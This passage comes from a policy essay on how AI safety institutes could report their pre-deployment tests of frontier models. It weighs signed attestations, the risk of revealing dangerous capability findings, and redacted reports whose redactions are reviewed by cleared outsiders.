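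For the most sensitive subjects, the tester could sign a short statement. UK AISI's passage in the Sonnet 4.5 card and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report are both close to this. An institute could state which version it tested, when, with what safeguards and in which domains, and whether the developer described the work accurately. It could do this even for chemical weapons without releasing a score.

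A statement of agreement or disagreement would be more informative but also riskier. If an institute announced that a model gave real help with chemical weapons, it would tell attackers which model to try. It could wait until the developer had put stronger protections in place, or confirm only the facts of the test. Readers might also treat a signature as approval, which both institutes have tried to avoid. Using the same form for every model would reduce both problems, because an institute that signed only when satisfied would reveal its doubts by staying silent.

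A fuller option is a redacted report that explains its redactions. Anthropic has tried a version of this with its risk document on Mythos Preview. It gave the redacted text to its internal stress-testing team and other technical staff, planned to give it to some external reviewers, and asked all of them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Outsiders still cannot read the missing passages, but they no longer depend entirely on the author's word that the passages are dangerous and not merely embarrassing.

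The institutes could apply the same method to their tests of Claude, using a reviewer who has the necessary clearance but was not involved in the testing. If they had published even one sentence in 2025 on what they had removed, readers could have learned whether the "chemical risk analysis" included tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.
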